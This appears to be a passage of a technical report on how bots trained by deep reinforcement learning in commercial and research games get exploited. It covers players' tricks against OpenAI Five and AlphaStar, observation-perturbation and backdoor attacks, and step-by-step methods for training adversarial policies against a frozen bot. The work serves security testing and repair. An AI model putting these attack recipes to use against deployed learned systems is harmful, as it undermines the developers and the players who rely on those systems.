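# Exploitable Weaknesses in Video-Game Bots Trained by Deep Reinforcement Learning: Attacks, Testing and Repair

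## Video-game opponents trained by reinforcement learning

Many video games need computer-controlled opponents, which players call bots. For most of the medium's history, programmers have written bots' behaviour by hand as rules, but in the past few years some studios have begun to get part of it from deep reinforcement learning. In this method, a neural network plays the game repeatedly, the developer's software scores what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that high scores become more frequent. A learned bot is one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from such training.

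Bots trained by reinforcement learning can beat strong players and still lose to someone who plays in an unusual way. An exploit is a repeatable way of beating a bot through a specific weakness, using only legal moves. In a football game, for example, a certain run across the penalty area might always leave the goalkeeper in the wrong place. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA), warns that players who discover such a weakness can use it systematically to score goals, which spoils the game.

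### Hand-coded opponents

A finite state machine is a graph of states, each with its own actions, plus triggers that move the bot between states. For example, the hand-coded goalkeeper in EA SPORTS FC 25, EA's football simulation, has a positioning state and a saving state, and a shot triggers the switch from positioning to saving. A behaviour tree arranges decisions as branches. Some nodes run their child tasks in sequence, others select one child according to the situation, and the tasks at the ends of the branches are the character's actions. The soldiers in EA's shooter Battlefield 6 combine a behaviour tree with a planner, which searches backwards from a goal for a chain of actions that reaches it.

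Designers like these systems largely because they can read and edit them, but the systems become harder to manage as they grow. The goalkeeper's positioning state is itself a state machine, with a state for each kind of situation, and Sestini and colleagues describe it as hard to extend and maintain. The goalkeeper's movement also looks wrong because players can see it switch suddenly between states.

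Jing-Wen Yang, who heads the team for intelligent characters at Tencent Games, described the trade-off between rules and reinforcement learning in a conference talk covered by Inven Global's *Tencent Unveils Shooter AI Agent That Rejects Player Orders*. Rules are reliable and predictable but cannot go beyond their script, while reinforcement learning is good at acquiring specific skills but needs a clear task and a way to score it. Goalkeeper positioning is an especially clear task.

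### How a goalkeeper learns

Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, trained a network to position the goalkeeper. Every five frames, the network receives an observation of 110 numbers. Of these, 33 concern the keeper, such as its velocity and where the ball and the goal lie relative to it. Another 65 describe the five opponents closest to the goal, and the last 12 describe four teammates. The network returns an action of three numbers, two for the place to move to and one for the intensity of the movement.

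The policy is the function that turns observations into actions, and the policy network is the network that computes it. EA's policy network has five layers of 256 units. Strictly, it outputs an average and a spread for each of the three numbers, and training draws the action at random from that range so that the keeper tries slightly different things in the same situation.

The reward is the score that training tries to raise, and training finds whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not the designer intended it. The keeper earns reward for saves, deflections and staying near the line from the ball to the centre of the goal, while jerky movement reduces the reward. This penalty addresses a problem in early versions. The virtual keeper never tires, and the researchers found it easy to train one that beat the hand-coded keeper but moved in a noisy, implausible way. With help from a professional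 goalkeeper, they rewrote the reward until the movement looked human.

A save comes at the end of a long chain of small movements, so the algorithm needs some way to judge a movement before the shot arrives. The action-value function does this job:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow if the keeper takes action a and then keeps to its policy. E is the average over everything that might happen. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less; EA set it to 0.997, so a save 100 decisions away still counts for about 74% of an immediate one. V(s) is the same average when the policy also picks the first action. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's usual choice. Networks estimate these values during training, but the finished game needs only the policy network.

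Two training algorithms are common in games. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) collects play from the current policy, then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It clips each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) stores past play in a buffer and reuses it to train the action-value networks. It then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated value, with a bonus for staying somewhat random. EA chose SAC for the goalkeeper because the game is slow to simulate, so training has to get more out of each sample. One development machine yields about 120 samples of play per second, compared with thousands in typical research environments.

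The keeper practised scenarios rather than whole matches, because little happens in front of goal for most of a match. The early scenarios include a ball rolling slowly away from the goal while a striker stands idle, and the late ones include seven-a-side games against the most skilful hand-coded attackers. After 600,000 steps of training, which took 18 to 24 hours, the learned keeper saved 73.5% of 2,000 test shots, compared with 65.6% for the hand-coded keeper. An experienced human then played 400 short games without knowing which keeper was in goal, and the learned keeper saved 54% of shots against the hand-coded keeper's 48%. These results are decent evidence that the learned keeper is better, but only weak evidence about exploits, because one playtester in 400 games is a very small sample of what millions of players will try. Sestini and colleagues suspect that data from human players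 would cover situations their training missed.

EA's keeper trained against hand-coded strikers. The usual alternative is self-play, in which a policy trains against current or earlier copies of itself. A football studio would train one policy to control a whole team and put copies of it on both sides, so that the keeper faced better attacks as the policy improved. Self-play needs no human examples and provides an unlimited supply of opponents. A small example is a hobbyist's bot for the fan-made online card game ChoomBattler, which learned only by playing millions of games against copies of itself. PlayGround.ru's *Нейросеть стала финальным боссом игры* gives its record as more than 15,500 wins and 468 losses, about 97%. The developers found the account at the top of their rankings and, instead of banning it, turned it into a "final boss" that anyone can challenge.

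### Why EA replaced one module

The network took over only the goalkeeper's positioning. Hand-written rules still switch the goalkeeper into its saving state, and hand-written code still handles the save. Sestini and colleagues defend this arrangement in their 2026 paper. They argue that designers want control over how a character behaves, and that hand-written code still works better for some behaviours. A single network for everything would need more research and training time than a production schedule allows. Small policies are also easier to correct, because developers can retrain only the faulty part.

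Because this choice requires the network to work with all the other modules, the network must train inside the real game, which is why the data arrive so slowly.

EA also experimented with this approach in Battlefield 6. A network replaced the branch of the behaviour tree that moves a soldier across the ground, while the aiming and shooting systems stayed the same. PPO was the better fit here because up to 240 soldiers could train at once on a version of the game without graphics. Training took about two hours. The modified soldier won 11 of 20 duels against a fully hand-coded one. That is too few duels to rank the two, but the result is compatible with the researchers' goal of more natural movement at similar strength.

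The opponent is therefore a mixture of a network and the rules around it, and a weakness may lie in either one or in the handover between them. A player who scores with the same trick ten times in a row cannot tell which of these is at fault. Sestini and colleagues list the handover among their unsolved problems.

### Learned bots in commercial games

The best-known learned bots, AlphaStar for StarCraft II and OpenAI Five for Dota 2, were research systems that never became products. Both beat professional players, and OpenAI Five took months to train. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports agents that were competitive with professionals in a 3D fighting game. These systems show what the training methods can do, but they differ in size and purpose from an opponent that a studio sells.

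Sestini and colleagues at EA write that the company has adopted the method for the goalkeeper in the most recent release of its football series. They do not name the release, and the game does not necessarily use the same network as their experiments.

Sony AI's racing agent, GT Sophy, moved in stages from exhibition races to a paid product. In November 2022 it raced four of the world's top Gran Turismo drivers at an exhibition in Monaco that Sony AI and the game's developer staged (Sony AI, 2022). A 2023 update added version 2.0 to Gran Turismo 7, according to Engadget's *Gran Turismo 7's Power Pack DLC unlocks 24-hour racing on December 4* (2025). Sony AI (2025) then added version 2.1 to the mode in which players set up their own races. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025 in a paid PlayStation 5 add-on, which PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec III & Power Pack DLC available December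 4* listed at $29.99. The agent drives the rival cars in the add-on, according to the official Gran Turismo site.

The largest published figures come from Tencent. *Advancing DRL Agents in Commercial Fighting Games* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes Shūkai, which has fought players of Naruto Mobile since 2022 and had played more than 500 million matches when the paper was written. The game has over 400 characters, too many to train on every pairing, so the researchers trained one model with PPO on 50 characters and hid some identifying information from it to make it learn the game rather than particular opponents. Its training league resembles AlphaStar's. In the lower half of the ranking ladder, matchmaking may pair a player with either another human or Shūkai, and the designers want players not to notice the difference.

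Shūkai also loses some matches by design. Tencent runs it at three levels and creates the weaker ones by delaying the model's reactions and dropping some of its actions. A novice who beats the beginner level has therefore not found an exploit. Anyone who counts exploits in a commercial game has to separate these planned defeats from unplanned ones.

Tencent's shooter Arena Breakout has a more mixed design. In *Training Interactive Agent in Large FPS Game Map with Rule-enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) built an enemy soldier that appears mainly in high-level players' matches. Its policy, also trained with PPO, chooses posture, direction and when to fire. Another of its actions calls the game's ordinary route-finder to cross a map of 1,000 by 400 metres. A hand-written rule scatters the shots within a set radius to keep the aim believable.

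Some games use less machine learning than players believe. Players of the shooter Arc Raiders suspected that its robots were learning their habits. The design director, Virgil Watkins, denied this in PC Gamer's *Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning*. He said that the robots were trained with machine learning to walk and navigate, but that people wrote their attacks.

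Nearly everything public about these deployments comes from the companies that made them. The companies report save rates, ratings and how many players come back. Those figures show that learned bots are in real use, but provide little evidence of how often players exploit the bots' weaknesses.

### Production limits that matter for security

A learned bot in a commercial game works under constraints that research systems mostly avoid. Each call to EA's goalkeeper must finish within 200 microseconds, about 1.2% of the time available for one frame at 60 frames per second. In that time the game must gather the observation, run the network and return the action. The network has about 300,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training, and the whole call took 170 microseconds on the weakest hardware that Sestini and colleagues tested. The remaining 30 microseconds are not enough to run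 a second network of the same size to check the first, or to look ahead in any depth at what the striker might do.

Fast perception matters as much as a small network. In the Battlefield 6 experiment, the soldier observes a simple local map of obstacles because building it takes 14 microseconds, while probing the surroundings with 24 rays takes 27. The map leaves out moving obstacles, destruction and buildings with several floors. The goalkeeper receives no data on a sixth attacker. EA's preliminary tests found that including more opponents in the observation made no significant difference to performance, but this finding applies to ordinary play and leaves open whether someone could build an attack around the player the keeper cannot see.

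In single-player games, and in multiplayer games that connect players directly, the bot's neural network has to run on the player's own device, so the studio must plan for the weakest console it supports. Larger multiplayer games can run the network on the studio's servers. Running it on the device helps attackers, who can replay the same situation against the bot for hours without the studio noticing.

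Most importantly, the policy stays fixed between updates. The player's console only runs the network. Training happens at the studio on a powerful machine, and takes hours even after EA's efforts to shorten it. A human goalkeeper who concedes the same goal three times will try something else, but the trained goalkeeper cannot adapt during play, so a trick that beats it on one console will work on all the others until EA ships a corrected network.

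## How players beat learned bots, and what they gain

Someone can try to beat a learned bot in four ways: by altering what it observes or does, tampering with its training, studying a copy of its network, or playing against it until they find a weakness. Security researchers call this person the attacker and the bot the victim. The four methods require very different access, and only playing against the bot is open to everyone who owns the game.

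### What each attack requires

Much of the early research on attacking learned policies altered their observations. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained policies to play four Atari games from the screen image, then changed each image slightly before the policy received it. They chose the change with the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

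Here η is the change to the image x, θ denotes the network's parameters, and y is the policy's output, the weight it gives to each possible action. The loss J is low when the policy strongly favours its preferred action. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether brightening or darkening it raises J and so weakens that preference. The attack then changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises J.

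On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut the policy's score by half or more. An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart, so saving the picture erases a change this small. Another version of the attack changes a few pixels by a lot. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed. Kos (2017) found in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that crafted changes were about ten times as effective as random noise.

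To do any of this, the attacker has to get between the game and the network. In *Ruling StarCraft Game Spitefully*, a talk at the 2020 Black Hat security conference, Xing, Guo and colleagues call this impractical in an online game, because the attacker would have to find a vulnerability in the game server, get past its defences and hijack it. They estimate that this would take professional hackers a great deal of time and effort. Anyone with that much control over the server could probably change the score directly.

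The argument is weaker for a bot that runs on the player's own machine, as EA's goalkeeper does. A player who can edit the game's memory could give the network false positions for the strikers. But that player could presumably also move the ball into the net, and so would gain little by fooling the network.

Tampering with training requires access to the studio's training system or its data. An attacker with that access could plant a backdoor, which makes the finished bot fail when it encounters a hidden trigger. Ordinary players can't tamper with a bot trained only by self-play, because none of their matches enter its training. The risk grows if a studio trains on recordings of human play, because a large enough group of players could deliberately behave oddly in the matches it collects. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar on anonymised human games from StarCraft II's publisher.

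A network that runs on a console must be stored there in some form, so a skilled attacker can try to extract it. Huang and colleagues measured how much having the network helps by comparing attacks computed on the victim's own network with attacks computed on a substitute policy they had trained for the same game. Attacks computed on the substitute were weaker, and even weaker when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm, but they still lowered the victim's score significantly in most games. Keeping the network secret therefore gives only partial protection.

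Attacking a bot by playing against it requires only black-box access, which means the attacker can play the bot and watch it but cannot see its network. Xing and colleagues consider this the practical route because any player can face the bot freely without hacking anything. Players can also change what the bot observes without breaking the rules. For example, much of the input to EA's goalkeeper network describes opposing players, so a striker can alter it by running in a strange pattern. Players can produce only the inputs that match something they can do on the pitch, while editing memory could produce others. An attacker can automate the search for weaknesses by training a second network against the bot, but people have also found many by hand.

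### Crouching in Super Smash Bros. Melee

Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a bot for a 2001 fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. The bot trained for two weeks against old copies of itself, always as the same character on the same stage. The researchers then took it to two major tournaments. In the results they list against ten ranked professionals, the bot finished ahead of every one, with 65 knockouts to 36 in total.

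One player beat the bot by crouching at the edge of the stage. The bot did not attack him, behaved very oddly and eventually fell off the other side. The researchers hypothesize that the bot had no practice against this tactic because the old copies of itself that it trained against had never crouched there.

Learning algorithms can also find weaknesses like this in hand-coded bots. In their experiments, some networks trained against the game's own hand-coded bot instead of against copies. They learned to stand at the edge of the stage and invite a two-part attack. The first blow landed, but the second missed, and the hand-coded bot's momentum carried it off the stage.

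### OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five players control heroes, while computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along lanes towards the enemy's towers. OpenAI started with a bot for the one-on-one version, which beat several professionals in August 2017, around the time of The International, the game's world championship. *More on Dota 2* (OpenAI, 2017) describes how people beat the bot.

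The professional player Pajkatt won one game out of three by buying a magic wand, which restores health, unusually early. He baited the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but OpenAI had allowed only a few dozen combinations of items in training, so it had never fought anyone who owned a wand so early.

Three days later Sumail, a top one-on-one player, lost to the bot 6–0 and called it unbeatable. OpenAI also set the bot up at an event where visitors could try to beat it "by any means possible". They played more than 1,000 games, and three approaches worked.

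The strangest exploit was creep pulling. The player stood behind the bot's outer towers, where the bot's creeps appear, and got them to chase. After the player had done this several times, dozens of creeps were following them around the map, and the bot's tower slowly fell. The player never had to outfight the bot, which failed to deal with a tactic that copies of itself had never used against it in training.

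Another approach was to buy two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which together made the player much faster than the bot at the start. That was enough for a quick first kill, but the player then had to turn the lead into a second one. In the last approach, the player hit the bot with three to five "razes", a damaging spell, in quick succession before it had gained a level. Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed this. According to OpenAI, 58% of players are rated below 3,000, so these were experts, and their wins look more like skilled play than a trick anyone could copy.

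Some odd tactics failed. For example, one player tried to distract the bot by rushing at it with his courier, the animal that carries items to a hero.

OpenAI thought it could fix these faults by adding the missing situations to training, as it had done with Pajkatt's wand. It expected more trouble in the five-on-five game, where a bot would face situations too strange and numerous to list in advance.

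### The OpenAI Five Arena

In August 2018, the five-a-side system, OpenAI Five, had already won a series against a team of very strong players when a live audience picked its heroes for the last game, trying to make it lose. The humans won that game, as OpenAI (2018) reports. This was a handicap rather than an exploit, because an ordinary opponent cannot choose the bot's heroes, but it led the bot into positions that it played badly.

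In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OG's captain, N0tail, said afterwards that his team would surely win at least one game out of five, and more if they could keep playing (quoted in Irpan, 2019). Irpan predicted that some member of the public would find a weakness, because the number of people trying would matter more than their skill. OpenAI opened the bot to the public for four days, saying it wanted to find out how exploitable the system was (OpenAI, 2019).

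OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that its bot won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. According to GamesBeat, the first human win came after 459 games. The 99.4% slightly overstates the bot's strength, because OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Many players quit once they were losing, and some quit right after the heroes had been chosen. The bot won 99.0% of the games that people played to the end, or 4,075 of 4,117.

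The wins were spread very unevenly among teams. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) credits one team with ten of the 42 wins and says that three others won three in a row. These figures don't quite match OpenAI's, since 29 winning teams with that spread would need at least 44 wins. ONE Esports says that the ten wins were consecutive and that the team used split-pushing throughout. Split-pushing means spreading out to attack several lanes at once instead of meeting the enemy in one big fight.

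Split-pushing may have worked against OpenAI Five by denying it large group battles. OpenAI reports that early in training, the bot prioritized these battles and fell far behind when the other team avoided them. The final version had learned to gather resources when it was behind, but it still relied heavily on group battles. The paper's section on human opponents gives only totals and does not explain how the bot lost.

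The 99.4% win rate measures how the bot does against typical challengers, not against someone who has found an exploit, and a challenger's streak of ten wins is hard to attribute to luck. Most teams had little chance to look for exploits, since they played 2.3 games each on average. OpenAI retired the bot when the four days were over, so nobody could refine split-pushing or copy it. The Arena is good evidence that a casual challenger would rarely find a winning method, but it doesn't show what a month of determined practice would have turned up.

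### MaNa against AlphaStar

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and raise armies, and see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0. On 24 January 2019 he beat a newer version in a live game.

The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision*, by the game developer Shamus Young, describes the bot's mistake. AlphaStar had the larger army and was marching it towards MaNa's base when MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base and began doing minor damage. AlphaStar brought its whole army home, and MaNa flew his units away. When the army set out again, he came back. AlphaStar could have left a few defenders behind, or ignored the raid and won by attacking MaNa's base. Instead, it kept turning back, which gave MaNa time to build an army that could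 win.

Accounts of the game differ in detail. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) also describes MaNa repeatedly luring the army back, but with Stalkers, a walking unit, as bait. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), on the StarCraft site TL.net, reports that AlphaStar built the Stalkers and credits MaNa's win to good scouting and a powerful force of Immortals, a heavier unit. MaNa probably won with the Immortals after the raids gave him time to build them.

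DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) confirms the defeat but describes the loser as a prototype with only seven days of training. The prototype had to move a camera around the map, as a person does, whereas the agents that won in December could see the whole map at once, except for areas hidden from any player.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, weighs three explanations: trouble with the camera, too little training, and flaws that AlphaStar had all along. He leans towards the first two. The prototype seemed less able than its predecessors to handle events on opposite sides of the map. It had also received only as much training as a set of earlier agents that lost 94% of their games to the agents that beat MaNa.

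The camera version scored above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal rating, almost as high as the version that saw everything, which makes the camera a less convincing explanation for the loss. But the rating came from games among AlphaStar agents, so a bot could earn a high rating and still have the flaw if none of those agents raided a base the way MaNa did.

Later evidence makes the third explanation hard to dismiss. In July 2019 DeepMind put AlphaStar on the European ladder, StarCraft II's ranked competition, under anonymous accounts. Players who believed they had met it published recordings, in which Korzekwa found familiar kinds of mistakes. The suspected bot walled itself in with its own buildings, crowded its units into dangerous bottlenecks and kept to a plan that was failing. He was still unsure whether more training would have fixed these mistakes. MaNa's win shows that an exploit existed,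 but a single game against a modified prototype is little evidence of how many AlphaStar had.

Young had beaten a hand-coded bot in much the same way twenty years earlier. At its highest difficulty, the bot in the 1999 shooter Unreal Tournament was almost unbeatable in the open. He found a corridor it often used, stood out of sight beside the exit and fired rockets as soon as he heard the far door open. The bot walked into them every time and never took the longer route. Neither the hand-coded bot nor the trained one could learn from its mistakes during a match.

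### What a player gains

Players can exploit a bot to raise their rank in a ranked game. Tencent's Shūkai bot, for example, replaces human opponents in the lower half of Naruto Mobile's ladder. A player who could recognise the bot and knew a reliable way to beat it would climb past people who had earned their places against stronger opponents. The advantage would end higher up the ladder, where the bot no longer appears.

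Studios can make this harder by hiding which opponents are bots, but players tend to find out. AlphaStar's ladder accounts could be identified in replays because they never used control groups, the saved selections of units that good players rely on constantly. Lowko, a StarCraft II commentator, beat one of these accounts and realized it was AlphaStar when he watched the replay. A player who can recognize the bot during the match can choose a trick in time to use it.

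Some games also award experience points, currency or equipment for defeating bots, so players who find an easy win can repeat it to collect more. This can happen with hand-coded bots as well as learned ones. Battlefield 6's soldiers, for example, are hand-coded except in EA's experiment with learned movement. Players who farmed those hand-coded soldiers for points would be exploiting hand-written rules or generous rewards, so their success would not be evidence of weaknesses in learned policies. A studio can reduce the temptation by capping the rewards for defeating bots.

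A cash prize for beating a bot would give players more reason to look for weaknesses, but also a reason to keep them secret, since a single working trick could be worth the whole sum. Players who want recognition share what they find. OpenAI posted every Arena result on a public leaderboard, and StarCraft players freely shared their recordings of AlphaStar. This is better for the developer, who learns of the weakness at the same time as everyone else.

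Exploiting a bot can harm other players, and EA's goalkeeper is a clear example. When two people play each other and the game controls both keepers, a striker's exploit works against the other person's keeper. The exploit targets a network, but the opponent loses the match and can do little about it until the studio corrects the network. Sestini and colleagues aim to do that within about four hours of training.

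### Balance or security

One can object to the terms "attacker" and "victim", because a player who beats a bot with legal moves hasn't broken into or stolen anything. Games have always had tactics that work too well, and designers deal with them by adjusting the rules, which they call balancing. On this view, Pajkatt played a clever game, and calling his use of a magic wand an attack makes good play sound like wrongdoing.

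People who work on learned bots describe exploits in different terms, some as attacks and others as bugs. Xing and colleagues presented their work at a security conference and included a threat model, which states what an attacker can and cannot do. EA's researchers treat exploits as bugs to find and fix, and OpenAI likewise called Pajkatt's win a bug. Some of the security language comes from outside games. Huang and colleagues worried that someone could paint marks on a road to confuse a self-driving car, and they used Atari games because they were convenient for studying that danger. A bot in a football game does not pose the same physical risk, even if it was trained in a similar way.

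Altering a bot's observations, tampering with its training and copying its network are clearly security problems, because each involves getting at something the developer meant to keep out of reach. Exploits through ordinary play are harder to classify, and the best guide is who they harm. If someone finds a way past the computer's goalkeeper in a single-player season, they spoil only their own game, and the studio has a balance problem. In a ranked match, the same trick hurts another player's results. If the game also awards items that players can sell, a reliable trick lets them extract money, and the studio has reason to treat it like fraud even though every move is within the rules.

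The choice of word affects what a studio tests for. Studios usually start balancing a bot from its average results, and one that wins 99.4% of its games against the public looks finished, or even too strong. A security tester would want to know how one team won ten times, and whether another team could do the same after watching the replay.

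## Training an adversarial policy against a fixed bot

To automate the search for exploits, an attacker leaves the finished bot unchanged and trains a second network to beat it. This second network, called an adversarial policy, learns to beat that one bot, whether or not it plays well against other opponents.

### How a fixed bot turns two players into one

In a two-player game, the next situation depends on both players' actions. If the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action b in situation s, the game moves to situation s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b). If the victim were also learning, its behavior could change during training, and an action that once worked for the attacker might later fail.

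A bot with a frozen network is different. It always draws its action from the same policy, π(b | s), so the attacker can average over the victim's choices:

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The left-hand side no longer contains the victim's action. For the attacker, the victim has become part of the environment, like gravity or the walls of the arena, and the game is now an ordinary one-player problem that PPO can handle. (If the victim's network has a memory, s has to include the contents of that memory too.)

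*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) gives an example from rock-paper-scissors. An attacker trained against a victim that always plays rock soon learns to play paper and wins every time, but it loses every time if the victim then switches to scissors.

The attacker doesn't know π and so can't calculate the sum, but it doesn't have to. Every match supplies examples of how the victim responds, and reinforcement learning works from examples. This is why black-box access is enough. The procedure is short:

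1. Put the frozen victim on one side and an untrained network on the other.
2. Play a batch of matches and record what the attacker observed, what it did and what reward it received.
3. Update the attacker's network with PPO, leaving the victim's network alone.
4. Repeat until the attacker's win rate stops rising.

Researchers have mainly disagreed about the reward in step 2.

### Maximising the attacker's own reward

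Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used the plainest objective, the attacker's own expected reward:

maximise E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

In their experiments, the attacker received a reward only at the end of a match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The victims were bots that controlled simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Other researchers had already trained them by self-play, for between 680 million and 1,360 million steps, and released them. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as any victim, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

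The clearest result came from You Shall Not Pass, a game in which a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of matches against the runner, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Training found particular positions that the runner handled badly; strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat it. Gleave and colleagues also tested a blocker that moved at random and another that lay limp, and both won less than 1% of the time. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, random and limp goalkeepers won between 30% and 50% of matches, so a trained goalkeeper's high win rate overstates what training achieved.

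In Sumo Humans, two humanoids try to knock each other down or out of a ring. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle, since a player who falls loses and it couldn't win by lying down. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of matches. Against two other victims, the attackers won only 62% and 45% of matches, less often than normal opponents did. The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants, the same game with four-legged robots.

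The 86% figure comes from the best of five training runs. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) repeated the attack eight times and got an average only slightly above 50%, which they attributed to the choice of starting conditions. Bui and colleagues got 56%. An attacker needs only one good run, so the best result is a reasonable measure of the danger to the bot, while the averages better indicate how reliably the method works.

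### Changing what the victim does

A reward at the end of the match tells the attacker that it won, but not which of its moves upset the victim. Wu and colleagues therefore added a term to the PPO objective that rewards disruptive moves directly:

maximise L_PPO + λ · ( ‖â − a‖₁ − ‖ô − o‖₁ )

L_PPO is the usual PPO objective. In the recorded match, o and a are the victim's next observation and action, while ô and â are its probable next observation and action if the attacker had moved differently. Each pair of bars denotes the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. The added term is largest when a small change in the victim's observation causes a large change in its action.

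The idea assumes that a well-trained victim usually picks a good action, so changing that action will tend to hurt it. This isn't always true, because the new action may be the right reply to the attacker's new move. L_PPO remains in the objective so that the attacker is still trained to win.

The attacker can't rewind a match to try another move, so it trains two helper networks, one to predict the victim's next observation and one to imitate the victim's policy. Both learn from the matches the attacker is already playing.

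The weight λ changes from moment to moment according to how much the victim's decision depends on the attacker. To estimate this, Wu and colleagues use gradients of the imitation network, which show how strongly each number in the observation affects the action. They then keep only the numbers that describe the attacker, weighted by importance, and measure how far the predicted action shifts. If that shift is I, the weight is

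λ = 1 / (1 + I)

When I is 0, the numbers about the attacker are enough to reproduce the victim's action, and λ is 1. When I is 3, other things matter more, and λ falls to 0.25. (The researchers also rescale λ to lie between 0 and 1.)

In You Shall Not Pass, this attack won about 60% of matches, compared with about 50% for the plain PPO attack. In a version of Pong, against a victim the researchers had trained themselves, it won 100%, compared with 90% for the plain attack. It also learned faster, reaching a 50% win rate in You Shall Not Pass after 11 million steps, while the plain attack took 20 million.

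The gain of ten percentage points is modest, and it depended on applying the disruption term at moments when the victim was responding to the attacker. With a constant λ, the attack did no better than plain PPO, and with a weight based on random importance scores, it won only about 40% of the time.

Giving the attacker the victim's real policy network instead of the imitation made almost no difference. A studio that keeps its network secret would therefore gain little protection against this attack.

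### Subtracting the victim's reward

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, changed the objective in another way. Their attacker maximises the difference between its own expected reward and the victim's:

maximise V_attacker − V_victim

The attacker's objective can change which plan it chooses. Suppose an attacker in a strategy game has two options. Plan A is to build a large economy peacefully, which earns the attacker 10 points and leaves the victim with 9. Plan B is to raid the victim's workers, which earns the attacker 7 and leaves the victim with 2. An attacker that maximises its own reward picks A, because 10 is more than 7. An attacker that maximises the difference between its reward and the victim's picks B, because 7 − 2 = 5 and 10 − 9 = 1. The attack by Wu and colleagues could pick either plan, because it adds a bonus for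 disrupted actions to the attacker's own reward, and these totals don't include that bonus.

The two simpler objectives can differ only if the rewards are not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, raising one player's reward always lowers the other's by the same amount. Training rewards are often not zero-sum because developers give both players points for useful intermediate steps, such as gathering resources. They do this because a bot learns very slowly from wins and losses alone.

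To train the attacker, Guo and colleagues use one network to estimate the attacker's future reward and another to estimate the victim's. Both take only the attacker's observation as input. Ordinary PPO would use only the attacker's advantage, but here the update follows

E[ ρ · (A_attacker − A_victim) ]

where ρ compares the action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. A_attacker is the usual advantage. A_victim measures how much the attacker's action raises the victim's expected reward above its usual level. An action that earns the attacker nothing but costs the victim a lot now counts as a good action. As in PPO, the algorithm clips both parts.

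The researchers prove that the gap between the two players' values never shrinks under an idealised form of this update. They run a clipped version that approximates it. Bui and colleagues later described the objective more simply, as equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning in which the attacker's reward at every step is its own reward minus the victim's.

The method takes about 1.4 times as long to run as the plain attack. On a server with 32 processors, for example, it took 20 hours for You Shall Not Pass, compared with 16.

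### Forcing a draw in Sumo Ants

The choice of objective can greatly affect what an attacker learns. Under the original rules of Sumo Ants, a match is a draw if a player falls out of the ring before touching its opponent. Guo and colleagues trained an attacker that learned to jump out of the ring as soon as the match began. It won or drew about 88% of its matches, and nearly all of those were draws.

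The attacker jumps off the edge because of how the game is scored. A winner receives 1,000 points and a loser receives −1,000, but in a draw both players receive −1,000. An attacker that maximises only its own reward has no reason to prefer a draw to a loss, since it receives −1,000 either way. For an attacker that maximises the difference between its own reward and its opponent's, a loss is worth −2,000 and a draw is worth 0, so jumping off the edge is a big improvement if winning is hard. The plain PPO attacker in the same experiment stood still.

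Gleave and colleagues had closed this loophole in their own experiments by changing the rule so that a player who falls loses even without contact.

The trick exploits the game's rules more than any weakness in the bot. Once the attacker has jumped, nothing the victim does can change the result, and hiding the attacker from the victim made almost no difference. A studio that found a similar trick in its game should change the scoring rather than the network. Automated attackers are still useful for finding such loopholes, but anyone who looks only at the victim's falling win rate could easily mistake a loophole for a weakness in the policy.

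### The StarCraft II experiment

The result closest to a commercial game is from StarCraft II, where Guo and colleagues had both players control the Zerg, one of the game's three factions. Their attacker averaged a 98% win rate over six training runs, compared with 31% for the plain PPO attacker. This gap was far larger than in the robot games.

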